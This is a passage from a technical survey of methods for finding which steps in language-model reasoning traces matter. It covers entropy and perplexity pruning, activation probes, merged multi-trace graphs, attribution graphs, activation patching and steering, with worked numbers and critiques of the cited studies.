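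The information bound also doesn't measure computation. The decimal value of hexadecimal 66666 follows from the question, so writing down 419,430 adds no information in this sense. A model that converts numbers reliably would write it with very low entropy, but might not be able to reach the answer, 19, without it. High entropy doesn't show that a step matters either, because the bound is only an upper limit.

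Predictability is an even worse guide to which single tokens matter. Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, trained small models on shortened traces. At high compression, accuracy dropped sharply when they had deleted the most predictable tokens first. It held up better when they had repeatedly deleted the token whose removal least reduced the likelihood of the remaining reasoning and the answer. On grade-school problems, the second method kept equations longest and deleted pronouns and other references early. Li and colleagues likewise found that deleting individual low-entropy tokens hurt accuracy once about 20% of the text was gone, while deleting whole steps was safe up to about 40%.

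### Perplexity-guided removal

Other methods delete each step in turn and measure the change in perplexity. They still intervene on every step they score, but each test takes only a forward pass instead of sampled continuations. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMOPro*, score step i as

PIR(i) = ln [PPL(answer without step i) / PPL(answer with step i)],

where PPL is the perplexity of the answer's tokens. Suppose an answer has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 when the step is present and 0.6 and 0.3 when it is missing. The perplexities are 1/√0.72 ≈ 1.18 and 1/√0.18 ≈ 2.36, so the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. This is the leave-one-out necessity divided by the number of answer tokens. If the trace contains the same result twice, both copies will therefore score near zero again.

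Xiao and colleagues avoid some of the danger by keeping what they call progressive reasoning, the steps that directly develop the solution. They prune only low-scoring steps that verify a result, try another method or correct an error. These three types made up 29–40% of the tokens in their datasets. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the pruned traces scored 0.9–6.6 points higher than models trained on the original traces and wrote 3–41% fewer tokens.

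In *Stepwise Perplexity-Guided Refinement for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Cui, He and colleagues (2025) repeatedly choose the step whose removal gives the lowest perplexity, and either remove it or merge it into a neighboring step. In one example, 4 of 40 students are absent and three-quarters of the rest are in the classroom. Deleting the sentence that calculates 40 − 4 = 36 would leave 36 unexplained in the next line, so they merge the two lines into (40 − 4) × 3/4 = 27.

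They tested this on short worked examples in prompts. For converting numbers between bases, they reduced the examples from 12 steps to 9. Merging steps lowered a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 95.6% to 94.4%, while removing random steps lowered it to 86.6%. For linear equations, going from 7 steps to 4 barely affected the large model's accuracy but lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's from 82.0% to 71.4%. A step that one model can skip may therefore be necessary for another.

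When Cui and colleagues prepared training examples for two weaker models, they selected better steps using a stronger model's perplexities than using the weaker models' own. This is convenient for building a dataset, but it suggests that perplexity partly measures text quality, which makes it a less direct guide to how a particular model used its steps.

Prune-on-Logic, the method in *Can Pruning Improve Reasoning?* (2025), uses a language model to turn the trace into a graph of logical dependencies. It then scores steps by how much perplexity changes when they are missing and removes low-scoring ones, with constraints meant to preserve the logic. For example, if removing one step raises perplexity from 1.50 to 1.52 and removing another raises it from 1.50 to 2.10, the first step is the better candidate for removal.

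The researchers pruned steps from across the whole chain, from the reasoning steps only, or from the verification steps only, then trained small models on the shortened traces. Pruning only verification steps improved the small models' accuracy and reduced the number of tokens they wrote. Those steps may still have been useful to the model that wrote the original traces.

### Steps that are safe to drop but worth studying

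A step can be pruned for efficiency if the model can reach the answer without it, but an interpretability researcher wants to know what the step did in the original run. In the trace about 66666, sentence 13 switches to decimal. Xiao and colleagues would probably class it as trying another method, which makes it eligible for pruning. It would also score low, because the arithmetic that follows is enough to reach 19. Their rule could therefore delete the sentence with the highest counterfactual importance in the trace.

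The same applies to checks and corrections. A developer can delete a successful check because it doesn't change the answer, but someone studying how models detect their own errors needs to keep it.

Entropy is more promising as a way to choose which sentences to resample, because resampling can only reveal an effect if the model sometimes writes something else. When a sentence's total entropy is close to zero, nearly all the replacements will be identical to the original, and the analyst can skip it. Average per-token entropy is less suitable, since one uncertain word at the start of a long sentence can change what the rest of it says while the average stays low. This filter would reduce the number of rollouts, but resampling would still be needed to find which of the remaining sentences matter.

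### Probes that read importance from activations

Singh and Hakkani-Tür found that attention scores could predict the order in which their method deleted tokens. This suggests that a model's internals contain information about which text the model doesn't need, although Singh and Hakkani-Tür do not present the deletion order as a causal explanation of the model's computation.

Nikankin and colleagues tested this for whole steps, using labels from the gradient-guided search for cores. They label steps in the final core as important, and steps that the search leaves out in its first stage, for having little influence on the answer, as removable. Steps that the search deletes one by one in its second stage get no label because their importance is in between. By the averages the paper reports, 40–53% of the steps in the sufficient prefixes have no label, so the probe's accuracy applies only to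 the clearer cases.

A small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units classifies each step. Its input is the model's activations from every layer, averaged over the step's tokens, as the model processes the problem and the reasoning. Half of the steps in the data are removable, so chance accuracy is again 50%. The next table gives accuracies on HARP. In the second column, the model processed the step without the problem or any earlier reasoning.

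| Model | Full context | Step alone | Full context, labels from random-order search |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.0% | 68.9% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 80.6% | 56.7% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 82.5% | 57.3% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek 14B | 82.5% | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 81.6% | 70.5% | 80.9% |

Nikankin and colleagues describe the loss from removing context as 10–20%, but their detailed results range from about 8 to 25 points across the two datasets. It makes sense that context is needed, because the same calculation may be new in one trace and a repetition in another.

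Attention only carries information forward, so a step's activations contain nothing about the text that comes after it. The probe can therefore predict a step's importance before the model writes the later steps that depend on it. An analyst could run the probe on a whole trace in one forward pass, although training it requires many labeled steps.

The last column of the table reports a check for circularity. Gradients depend on the model's activations, so a probe might just learn to reproduce the gradient ranking that helped create its labels. Nikankin and colleagues repeated the search with steps in random order and trained new probes on the resulting labels. On HARP, accuracy stayed at 80–83%. On MATH-500, it fell somewhat for every model, to 75–80%. Probes trained on random labels performed at chance. This is good evidence that the probes detect something about removability itself. The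 cores also can't be entirely arbitrary, because no probe could predict which of two interchangeable steps a random search would keep.

The probes may also have relied on recognizing individual traces, which this control doesn't rule out. The paper describes splitting the labeled steps, not the problems, into training and test sets, so steps from one trace could end up in both. The proportion of core steps varies between traces, with a standard deviation of 14–18 percentage points on HARP. A probe could learn whether most steps in a trace were removable, then use this to classify the test steps from that trace. Removing the context would make the trace harder to recognize, which could account for part of the drop. The paper also reports each probe's best test accuracy over 30 rounds of training, which makes the results slightly optimistic. Testing the probes on new problems would show how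 much of their accuracy remains.

### What the probes have learned

Simple features of the text do not explain the probes' predictions. Nikankin and colleagues looked at a step's position and length, its numbers and arithmetic symbols, its similarity to the problem and to earlier steps, and phrases typical of planning or checking. Each feature correlated only weakly with the predictions. A linear regression on all of them did better than chance but much worse than the probe. Classifiers based on word patterns, sentence embeddings or a small language model also did worse than the probe, though the small language model improved when given the context.

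The authors conclude that activations contain information about importance that the text does not reveal. But activations are computed from the text, and the authors' test of transfer between models suggests that the information is available to any capable model that processes the trace. They ran one model's traces through another model and trained a probe on the second model's activations to predict the first model's labels. This probe was about as accurate as one trained on the first model's own activations, and the two classified most steps the same way. Gemini may have performed poorly because it is hard to get that judgment from a prompt, not because the text lacks the information.

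However, a trained probe is less accurate when applied to a different model. Nikankin and colleagues learned a linear map between the activations of each pair of models and used it to apply the probe from one model to the other. Accuracy was 77–83% on the model the probe was trained on, 65–70% on other DeepSeek models and 50–67% across model families. Either the models represent importance differently or the map loses the relevant details.

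Attempts to interpret the probe failed. No single layer or token position was as informative as all of them together. The researchers also applied the logit lens to the weights of a simpler linear probe. This method translates a direction in the activations into the vocabulary tokens it most favors. The tokens had no visible connection to reasoning; one layer's list included "Haarlem" and "Cartoon". Individual predictions are also hard to explain. In gpt-oss-20b's traces, the probe correctly classified "So remainder 3" as important but missed "not perfect square".

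Even an accurate probe of this kind would predict only which steps survive deletion, so it may well classify sentence 13 as removable. To find turning points, an analyst would have to train a probe on counterfactual importance instead. At 100 rollouts per sentence, 10,000 training labels would require about 70 traces of the average length in *Thought Anchors* and 2.1 billion generated tokens. That is a lot of initial computation, but it could be worthwhile for someone who needs to screen thousands of traces from the same model.

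## What does comparing many traces of the same problem add?

Nearly all the methods described so far select steps from one trace at a time. Even intensive resampling usually begins with a single trace, which may be unusual for the model. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues tested whether probes, a word-frequency classifier and GPT-5.2 could tell from one trace whether the model rarely gives that answer. They scored each method by multiplying its accuracy on unusual traces by its accuracy on typical ones, so guessing would score 0.25. Most methods scored between 0.25 and 0.41. A single trace may contain little sign of how typical it is.

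An alternative, which its developers call global chain-of-thought analysis, is to collect many traces for one prompt, merge steps that have the same meaning, and study the resulting graph. Each trace is a path through the graph. An edge means only that one step came directly after another in some trace, whereas edges in graphs of a single trace usually show which steps depend on which.

### Merging steps that mean the same

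The researchers generated 1,000 traces per prompt, mostly with gpt-oss-20b. They split each trace into chunks, often shorter than a sentence, using handwritten rules that separate, for example, a new fact from a calculation or a provisional answer.

A program then merges chunks into clusters in which every pair of chunks has embeddings with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. For borderline cases, GPT-4o mini compares a few sentences from each of two clusters and labels the clusters as matching or not. Another algorithm uses these labels to form groups in which GPT-4o mini matched at least half of the possible pairs of clusters.

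These strict conditions are a response to semantic drift, which ruined the first version. That version merged any two chunks that were similar enough, and any two clusters that GPT-4o mini matched. Take three invented chunks about the number 66666:

> A. That gives 20 bits.
>
> B. So is it 20 bits or 19?
>
> C. The answer is 19 bits.

Suppose chunks A and B have a similarity of 0.8, as do B and C, but A and C have a similarity of only 0.6. The first version would put all three in one cluster because B connects A and C, even though A and C give different answers. With thousands of chunks, these chains of similar pairs produced clusters of unrelated ideas. The revised version would merge B with either A or C, but not both.

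*Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a similar combination of embeddings and a language model to merge steps from 12 traces per question, three from each of four models. Human annotators agreed with 98% of the decisions to keep two steps apart but only 83% of the decisions to merge them. Without the language model's check, the accuracy of the answers derived from the graphs fell from about 70% to 67.5%. Asking the language model about steps pair by pair took 1,247 calls per question instead of about 17 and made no significant difference.

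In tests of global analysis on six prompts, traces averaged 316 tokens and 33 nodes. The graph took up 28.78 kilobytes, about a thirty-fifth the size of the original traces. Each node covers roughly ten tokens, so most of this saving must come from traces sharing nodes. The graphs are still hard to read. One drawn from 100 traces of a logic puzzle was a dense tangle with no obvious structure.

### Predicting how a partial trace will end

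To test whether the graph preserves anything useful, the researchers used it to predict how often the model would answer correctly from a given point in a trace. For each prompt, they cut about 100 traces at random points, had the model continue 150 times from each, and used the share of correct continuations as the value to predict.

The prediction comes from finding complete traces that resemble the partial one. If the partial trace has L nodes, the program slides a window of L nodes along each complete trace and looks for nodes that occur in both, in the same order. Other nodes may come between them. The score of a window is

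Σ [1 − H(v)],

where the sum runs over the matched nodes v. H(v) is the entropy, in bits, of the outcomes of all the traces that pass through v. If 90% of those traces end in the correct answer, H(v) is 0.47 and the match adds 0.53. A node that correct and incorrect traces visit equally often adds nothing. Each complete trace gets the score of its best window, and the prediction is the share of correct answers among the 20 best traces, weighted by their scores.

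The researchers tuned the method on one competition problem and tested it on six handwritten puzzles. They compared it with these alternatives:

- Gemini 3 Pro, given the partial trace alone.
- Gemini 3 Pro, given 20 of the complete traces as well.
- Three methods that compare embeddings without clustering, one using whole traces, one sentences and one chunks.
- A constant guess of 50%.

The graph had the lowest average error (root mean square), though Gemini with 20 traces did about as well. The constant guess beat all three embedding methods and Gemini without the traces. Giving Gemini all 1,000 traces cost about $280 per prompt, so the researchers tried it on only one puzzle, where it did slightly worse than with 20.

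The ranking changed with how predictable the outcome was. The first column below is the share of continuations with the less common outcome, whether that outcome was correct or incorrect.

| Less common outcome | Graph vs. Gemini with 20 traces | Graph vs. embeddings without clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | About the same | Much better |
| 10–30% | About the same | About the same |
| 30–50% | Better | Worse |

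The embedding methods did well in the last row only because they predicted between 30% and 50% for most partial traces. This also explains how a constant guess could beat them overall. If the model nearly always succeeds from some point, predicting 40% is further off than predicting 50%.

A fairer constant would have been each prompt's own success rate, which the 1,000 traces already provide. The researchers don't report this comparison, so some of the graph's advantage may come from differences in puzzle difficulty. The partial traces also came from the same 1,000 traces used to build the graph, so each one's complete version would be among its best matches unless the program excluded it. The method also needs the path of every trace. At one byte per node label, the paths of 1,000 traces of 33 nodes would take 33 kilobytes, so the 28.78-kilobyte graph probably doesn't contain everything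 the prediction uses. The test does show that clustering helps, since the same procedure did much worse with unclustered chunks. Splitting sentences into chunks made little difference, since whole sentences worked almost as well.

### Grouping steps by strategy

The second method produces a much simpler graph by labeling each part of a trace with the strategy the model is using. Gemini 3 reads about 100 of the 1,000 traces and lists the main strategies, with keywords for each. A program then searches all the traces for these keywords and labels the text from each match to the next with the matching strategy. Strategies that last less than a couple of sentences don't count. The researchers first had a language model label the traces directly, but the results were unreliable.

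They checked the method on prompts where they knew what the graph should look like. One described a software bug with two possible causes, each with its own two follow-up tests, and told the model to start with one cause. The graph was the expected tree, with no edges between tests of different causes. Some edges led from a test back to the other cause, where the model had reconsidered. Another prompt asked for the minimum of x² + y² when x + y = 10. Several ways of solving this show that x and y must be equal, and their paths in the graph met at that step. Both checks are fairly easy, especially the first, because the prompt lays out the tree.

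On the problem about 66666, the method found two strategies. The model either converted the number to decimal and compared it with powers of two, or counted four bits per digit and removed the leading zero. Many traces switched between them repeatedly, some as many as six times. The turn to decimal in sentence 13 of the *Thought Anchors* trace is therefore something models often do on this problem, which a reader could not tell from that trace alone. But the strategy graph only records that a switch happened, so resampling is still needed to find out whether the switch changed the answer.

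Strategy graphs can also show differences between models. Given a + b = 7 and ab = 10, gpt-oss-20b and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to find a³ + b³. Many of gpt-oss-20b's traces reached the final arithmetic and then returned to an earlier strategy to check it. Claude mostly alternated between two strategies and never used a third, treating a and b as the roots of a quadratic equation.

### Averaging effects over many traces

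These graphs show which steps tend to accompany an answer, but not which steps cause it. *Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) has the same limitation. It clustered the sentences from all its traces and counted every sentence in a trace with a wrong answer, even a correct sentence, as part of a failure.

Macar and colleagues studied Qwen3-8B's decisions about whether to interview applicants for a mid-level information technology job. They chose eight résumés on which the decisions varied, with an average of 46% yes, and used 2,000 traces per résumé. They replaced names and pronouns with neutral words, then grouped similar sentences into 32 clusters. They could estimate causal effects because they resampled once from every sentence and averaged the changes in the model's decisions within each of the clusters.

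One new continuation says almost nothing about a single sentence. If the continuation before a sentence ends in no and the one after it ends in yes, the estimated effect is 100 percentage points, even if the true effect is two. Ivanova and colleagues therefore use dozens of continuations when they need a reliable label for a single point in a trace. But the errors are random and mostly cancel out when the analyst averages over many sentences. The standard error of a cluster's average effect is

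√(τ²/n + σ²/nm),

where n is the number of sentences, m is the number of continuations at each point, τ² is the variance of the sentences' true effects, and σ² is the variance that random sampling adds to a single difference. For yes/no decisions, σ² is at most 0.5.

If an analyst can run 2,000 continuations on each side and the true effects vary across sentences with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the average effect is 2.7 points with 100 continuations for each of 20 sentences, and 1.6 points with one for each of 2,000 sentences. Using more sentences reduces the error because it also averages over differences between them. *GraphPO* (2026) applies the same principle in training by pooling the outcomes of similar intermediate states.

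The next table shows how much the effects varied between résumés. Macar and colleagues list only the five most positive and five most negative effects for each résumé, so smaller effects of the same sentences are missing.

| Sentence | Résumés where it is listed | Change in yes decisions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" | 8 | +1.2 to +7.5 |
| "So maybe he's overqualified" | 4 | +1.0 to +1.3 |
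| "The job is for a mid-level IT role" | 3 | −1.6 to +1.1 |
| "Okay, let's see" | 3 | −1.6 to +2.0 |

The first sentence raised the rate of yes decisions for every résumé, and this consistency makes it the most convincing result in the table. Macar and colleagues suggest that the sentence reminds the model that an interview is not yet a job offer, so its standards can be lower.

The smaller effects are doubtful. "Okay, let's see" contains no information about the candidate, yet its effects are as large as many others in the lists. For one résumé, two clusters with almost the same representative sentence about the candidate's skills had effects of −1.9 and +3.7. If the traces averaged 32 sentences, each cluster would have about 2,000 sentences and a 95% margin of error of up to three points, which is larger than most of the listed effects.

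Macar and colleagues write that sentences describing a candidate as overqualified encouraged a "no" answer, but "So maybe he's overqualified" has a positive effect everywhere they list it. These findings may be consistent, because the effect compares the sentence with what the model would otherwise have written at that point. After several remarks about seniority, a tentative "maybe" could be milder than the alternatives.

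The study also looked at why decisions differed between names typical of Black women and of White men. Sentences that raised the rate of yes decisions tended to appear more often for the Black female names, with a correlation of .25 (p = .004). That p-value fits 16 clusters per résumé rather than 32. In the next analysis, which also used 16 clusters, the sentences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions. But this analysis did not use resampling, and a sentence such as "Therefore, the answer is no" would account for much of any difference without causing it.

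### What merging loses

A merged graph contains paths that no trace followed. Suppose one trace calculates 20 bits, checks its work and finds an error, while another calculates 19, checks its work and stops. If both start the check with the same words, the two checks merge into one node, and the graph has a path from 20 through the check to stopping. The node has a single set of outcomes, even though the check means something different in each trace. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reduces this problem by comparing everything written up to a given point instead of single steps, but longer texts are less likely to be similar enough to merge.

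Clustering can also hide rare steps. If a step appears once in 2% of 2,000 traces, there are about 40 examples, more than an analyst would usually find by studying one trace. But if those 40 are grouped into a cluster of 2,000 sentences, they would shift the cluster's average effect by only one point, even if each changed the decision rate by 50 points.

How often a step appears across traces is also a poor guide to whether it is correct. One question in *Reasoning Consensus* was whether Alice counted as a relative of the taxpayer Bob, her father's brother. Eight of the 12 traces wrongly treated Alice as the taxpayer, and only the other four reached the right answer. Parulekar and colleagues give more weight to steps that many traces share, but warn that this agreement supports a step without verifying it.

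The traces that researchers have merged so far are also short. Those in the global analysis averaged 316 tokens, and the chains in *Stochastic CHAOS* had between 3 and 10 steps. *Reasoning Consensus* reports a total of 15,800 tokens for 12 traces, so they averaged at most about 1,300 each. Generating 1,000 traces as long as those in *Thought Anchors* would take about 4.2 million tokens, far fewer than the 30 million needed to resample every sentence of one such trace. Merging them would be harder, because they would be about 13 times as long as the traces in the global analysis. With about 13 times as many chunks, there would be roughly 177 times as many pairs to compare.

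## What can be learned inside the model once steps are chosen?

A shortlist of steps narrows down where to look, but doesn't explain what the network does there. In the trace about 66666, resampling shows that sentence 13 shifted the model toward 19. It doesn't show what made the model write that sentence or how the model used it when generating later tokens. Nobody seems to have started with a trace of thousands of tokens, selected a step with a causal test, and then verified a mechanism in the original model. Several studies have done parts of this.

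### How an attribution graph explains one token

An attribution graph maps the computation behind a single output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) built such graphs for a small 18-layer model and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A network's individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers first trained a transcoder to substitute for the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process tokens separately. The transcoder has up to 30 million features, but only about a hundred are active at any one token, and many respond to something a person can recognize.

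With the substitute in place throughout, the small model's most likely next token matched the original's only about half the time, in a test that left out easy tokens. For each text they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the transcoder's errors back in as fixed numbers. They also hold the attention weights constant. The output then matches exactly, and the input to each feature becomes a simple sum of contributions:

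contribution = a × w,

where a is the activation of an earlier feature and w is the weight that connects it to the later one. A feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5, and one with an activation of 2 and a weight of −0.2 takes away 0.4. These contributions are the edges of the graph. The nodes are the active features, the tokens of the text, the transcoder's errors and the likeliest output tokens.

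Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. The method adds up the influence along all paths to the output, as CAGE does for sentences, but takes absolute values instead of setting negative values to zero. It then keeps the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the total influence, and prunes the edges between them with a threshold of 98%. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. The result can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which people group by hand into a simpler explanation.

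To check the graphs, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. Predictions were reasonably good for effects a few layers later but much worse for those many layers later.

The constant attention weights cause a more serious problem for reasoning traces. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The graph shows that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to that earlier word. Ameisen and colleagues say that such cases can make their graphs "essentially useless". Much of what an analyst wants to know about a long trace is why the model used a particular earlier step. For example, attention masking suggests that the model returned in sentence 66 to the idea about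 leading zeros from sentence 12. An attribution graph might show the information arriving from sentence 12, but not why the model retrieved it.

### Choosing a token within the step

Selecting a sentence from the average *Thought Anchors* trace narrows the possible targets from 4,208 tokens to about 29. The analyst still has to pick one, and that choice determines what the graph can help explain. A graph for "Alternatively", the first word of sentence 13, would help explain why the model left its earlier approach. A graph for "decimal" would help explain why the model chose this method once it had announced a change. Many of the remaining tokens only complete a phrase, so their graphs would mostly show grammar.

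A token's entropy can help the analyst choose a target, since a graph is most informative where the model could have written something else. The analyst can also compare the original sentence with its resampled replacements and start at the first word where their meanings diverge. To study how the model used a step, the analyst has to target a token in a later sentence and follow the edges back to the step's sentence.

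Selecting the target does not shorten the text before it. A full graph needs roughly one backward pass per active feature, so at a hundred features per token, a target at the end of a 4,208-token trace would take about 420,000 passes. Ameisen and colleagues reduce the computation for longer prompts by starting at the output and expanding only the most influential nodes. FlashTrace could help find the earlier passages that matter, as Pan and colleagues suggest, but removing the others would change the model's computation.

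Human effort is another limit. Anthropic reported that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits for prompts of tens of words, and that analyzing chains of thousands of words would require better methods and perhaps help from AI. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses the graphs to judge whether generated code is correct, also limits their size. Its software skips prompts longer than 550 characters and keeps at most 8,192 features per graph.

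### Graphs for individual reasoning steps

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) built one graph for each step in short chains of thought from Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model. They avoided reasoning models because searching and backtracking can obscure the computation in a single step. The main text doesn't specify which token of the step each graph starts from.

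They summarized each graph by properties such as its density and the number of active features, and trained a classifier to recognize incorrect steps from these properties. On arithmetic expressions, the classifier's AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.76 for the best alternative. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen incorrect step above a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. On grade-school word problems, the classifier's AUROC was only 0.70, compared with 0.63 for the best alternative. To catch 95% of the errors in the word problems, it would also have to flag 80% of the correct steps. A classifier trained on arithmetic had an AUROC of 0.57 on the word problems, so the signs of an error seem to be specific to the task.

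Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues traced one incorrect step to a component they could test. Asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then calculated 7 × 14 = 98 instead of adding the other 7. The graph for the incorrect step contained a highly active feature in the last layer associated with multiplication. When the researchers set this feature to zero and let the model write the step again, it added 14 and 7 and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

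This is good evidence that the multiplication feature contributed to the error. But a feature in the last layer is close to the output, so suppressing it may only prevent the model from writing a multiplication. The experiment doesn't explain why the model multiplied too early. Two corrected errors are also too few to show how often this approach would succeed.

### From 1,100 tokens of reasoning to one "Wait"

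The longest trace yet connected to a tested mechanism appears to come from Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*. They compared a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model with its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They kept the base model's MLPs and trained small transcoders, called adapters, to supply what reasoning training had changed. This change is much simpler than the full computation. In the version they studied, an average of 1.4 features were active per layer, or about 39 per token across the 28 layers.

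They used this adapted model to solve a competition problem. After about 1,100 tokens, it correctly concluded that the two number bases were 21 and 49, which sum to 70. Its most likely next word was "Wait". The graph for that word showed two main groups of features. Hesitation features directly promoted words such as "wait" and "hmm". Template features were active on the formatting tokens around the user's question and fed into the hesitation features. Earlier words of hesitation in the trace also had some influence. Neither the proposed answer, 70, nor any adapter feature for checking or doubt contributed meaningfully to the prediction of "Wait".

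Hu and colleagues then tested all 5,623 features of these two kinds, out of about 229,000, over complete responses. They removed the features from the adapted model and, separately, added them to a hybrid with the reasoning model's attention but the base model's MLPs. Without the added features, the hybrid's responses almost never showed hesitation.

| Starting model | Change | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
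|---|---|---|
| Adapted | None | 5.5 |
| Adapted | Hesitation features removed | 1.5 |
| Adapted | Both groups removed | 0.5 |
| Hybrid | Template features added | 0.2 |
| Hybrid | Hesitation features added | 1.5 |
| Hybrid | Both groups added | 8.2 |

Removing or adding as many as 50,000 random features had smaller effects. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the first three rows are not very surprising, because they chose the hesitation features for promoting these words. The last three rows are more informative because the two groups together had a far larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, which supports the connection between them in the graph.

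Removing both groups also shortened responses from 7,800 to 3,500 tokens. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, AIME 2025. Suppressing the features in the original reasoning model also shortened its responses, with a slight loss of accuracy. This test was cruder because the researchers had to suppress them at half strength to keep the output coherent.

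The mechanism explains why this model outputs "Wait" so often, but not why it did so after reaching 70. The template features sit on the same tokens at the start of every response, so they can't determine the timing. The graph also treats everything the base model does as background. If the base model already had a mechanism for detecting that an answer needs checking, the graph would not show it as a separate feature, so the absence of checking features is weaker evidence than it first seems.

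The word was also chosen as an example of hesitation, without any test of whether it changed the reasoning. Removing the features often left accuracy unchanged, so many of the hesitations they produce probably have little effect on the answer. The same tools could be applied to a word such as "Alternatively" at a turning point found by resampling, which would be closer to the purpose of a shortlist.

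### Moving activations out of a trace

An alternative to mapping a computation is activation patching, which shows what effect a chosen token's activations have in another run. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, used it on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with 1,319 grade-school math problems. They had each model reason step by step and stored its activations. They then asked the same question with an instruction to answer directly, and replaced the activations of the prompt's last token, in one layer, with those of a single token from the reasoning.

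Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems with reasoning and 8.7% without. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one transfer led to the correct answer, including nearly all of those where the original reasoning had failed. The 99.5% is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers tried every reasoning token in about half of the layers, which gives about 2,400 attempts for a 150-token trace. If useless transfers succeeded independently 1% of the time, 500 attempts would include at least one success for more than 99% of problems.

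The success rate of individual transfers is more informative. For Llama, it ranged from 18% to 33% depending on the layer and was highest in the middle layers. As a control, Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the activations used in successful transfers with random numbers of the same overall size. The model still answered correctly in 20.7% of these cases, so the content of the activations usually mattered.

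It is less clear what the activations contained. Transfers from the first quarter of the trace worked more often than those from the last quarter (34% compared with 22%), even though the model had worked out less of the solution at that point. Early transfers also more often made the model write out its reasoning, despite the instruction to answer directly. When it wrote a full chain, it was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% when it gave only an answer. Early activations may therefore mainly trigger reasoning. Inserting random numbers can't separate this effect from that of transferring part of the solution. Copying activations from the same position in a different problem's trace would, because they could trigger reasoning but couldn't supply the solution.

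Once an analyst has selected a step, strictly limiting the length of the new output would make the test more convincing. When the model was limited to fewer than 25 tokens, transfers from the last quarter recovered the most answers, as one would expect if those activations contained nearly finished results. But the researchers had to search at least 50 combinations of position and layer to find them.

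### Erasing activations at high-scoring steps

Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, tested whether steps with high attribution scores matter more than others nearby. They scored each step by multiplying its activations by the gradient of the answer's log-probability, then selected the top two. For comparison, they took the unselected step closest to them in position. They set the activations of each step to zero at the output of layer 18 and let the model continue. The score for each trace was

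Δ = C − (A₁ + A₂) / 2,

where C is 1 if the answer was correct after erasing the comparison step and 0 if not, and A₁ and A₂ are the same for the two selected steps. A positive score means that the selected steps mattered more.

The researchers could calculate the score for 488 of the 1,200 combinations of model, prompt and question. It was zero in 86% of those 488. Of the other 70 scores, 33 were positive and 37 negative, as one would expect if the attribution scores were unrelated to which steps matter.

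However, the experiment would have missed many real effects. The text of the trace stayed in place, so the model could often find the same result in another sentence. Later tokens could also attend to the erased step in layers up to 18, before the intervention took effect. The selected steps could even include the one that states the final answer. Singh and colleagues call this part of their study preliminary and make no claim about which steps carry causal weight. Its main lesson is that a comparison with steps at similar positions is easy to add, and that without it a few striking cases among the 33 positive ones might have looked like a success.

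### Directions for kinds of steps

Other studies look for what steps of the same kind have in common inside the model. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 label passages in reasoning traces with eight operations, such as recalling a formula, breaking a problem into parts and doing arithmetic. For each operation, they calculated the direction from the average activation of all other passages to the average activation of passages with that label. New passages whose activations lay further along a direction were more likely to have its label.

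Earlier classifiers of this type might only have recognized typical wording. In Qwen3-8B, the directions reached an average AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.85 for a classifier based on word counts and 0.72 for one based only on position in the trace. Activations for the same word also differed depending on the operation around it, most clearly in the middle layers. Wording alone is therefore unlikely to explain the directions' performance, though word counts are a weak baseline because they ignore context and word order. The labels are also uncertain, since GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human annotators on 76% of a small sample.

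Jeong and colleagues also prevented the first token of a passage from attending to the 30 tokens before it. This reduced the token's activation along the direction for the operation the passage was about to perform. The preceding text therefore helps prepare the operation, but hiding the most recent 30 tokens would disturb almost any computation. The researchers describe their study as mainly diagnostic and did not test whether changing activations along these directions changes the reasoning.

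Steering vectors provide that test. An analyst averages the activations over many sentences of one kind, such as backtracking, and subtracts the average over other text. Adding the resulting vector to the activations while the model writes should produce more backtracking, and subtracting it should produce less. Constantin Venhoff and others found both effects in DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models in 2025. Changing how often the model backtracks throughout a trace shows that the direction can control the behavior, but not that the model used it at a particular step, such as sentence 13. To test that, the analyst could subtract the vector only at the few tokens before the sentence, resample from there, and compare the result with that of subtracting a random vector of the same size.

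### Erasing a step from the weights

All these interventions leave what the model learned in training intact. If an analyst deletes the sentence "Pears are less dense than water", that fact may still be stored in the model's weights, and the model may still conclude that a pear floats. In 2025, Martin Tutek and others instead used a short round of training to erase the information in a step from a model's weights, then checked whether its answer changed. On multiple-choice questions that require combining several facts, erasing the information in key steps often changed the answer.

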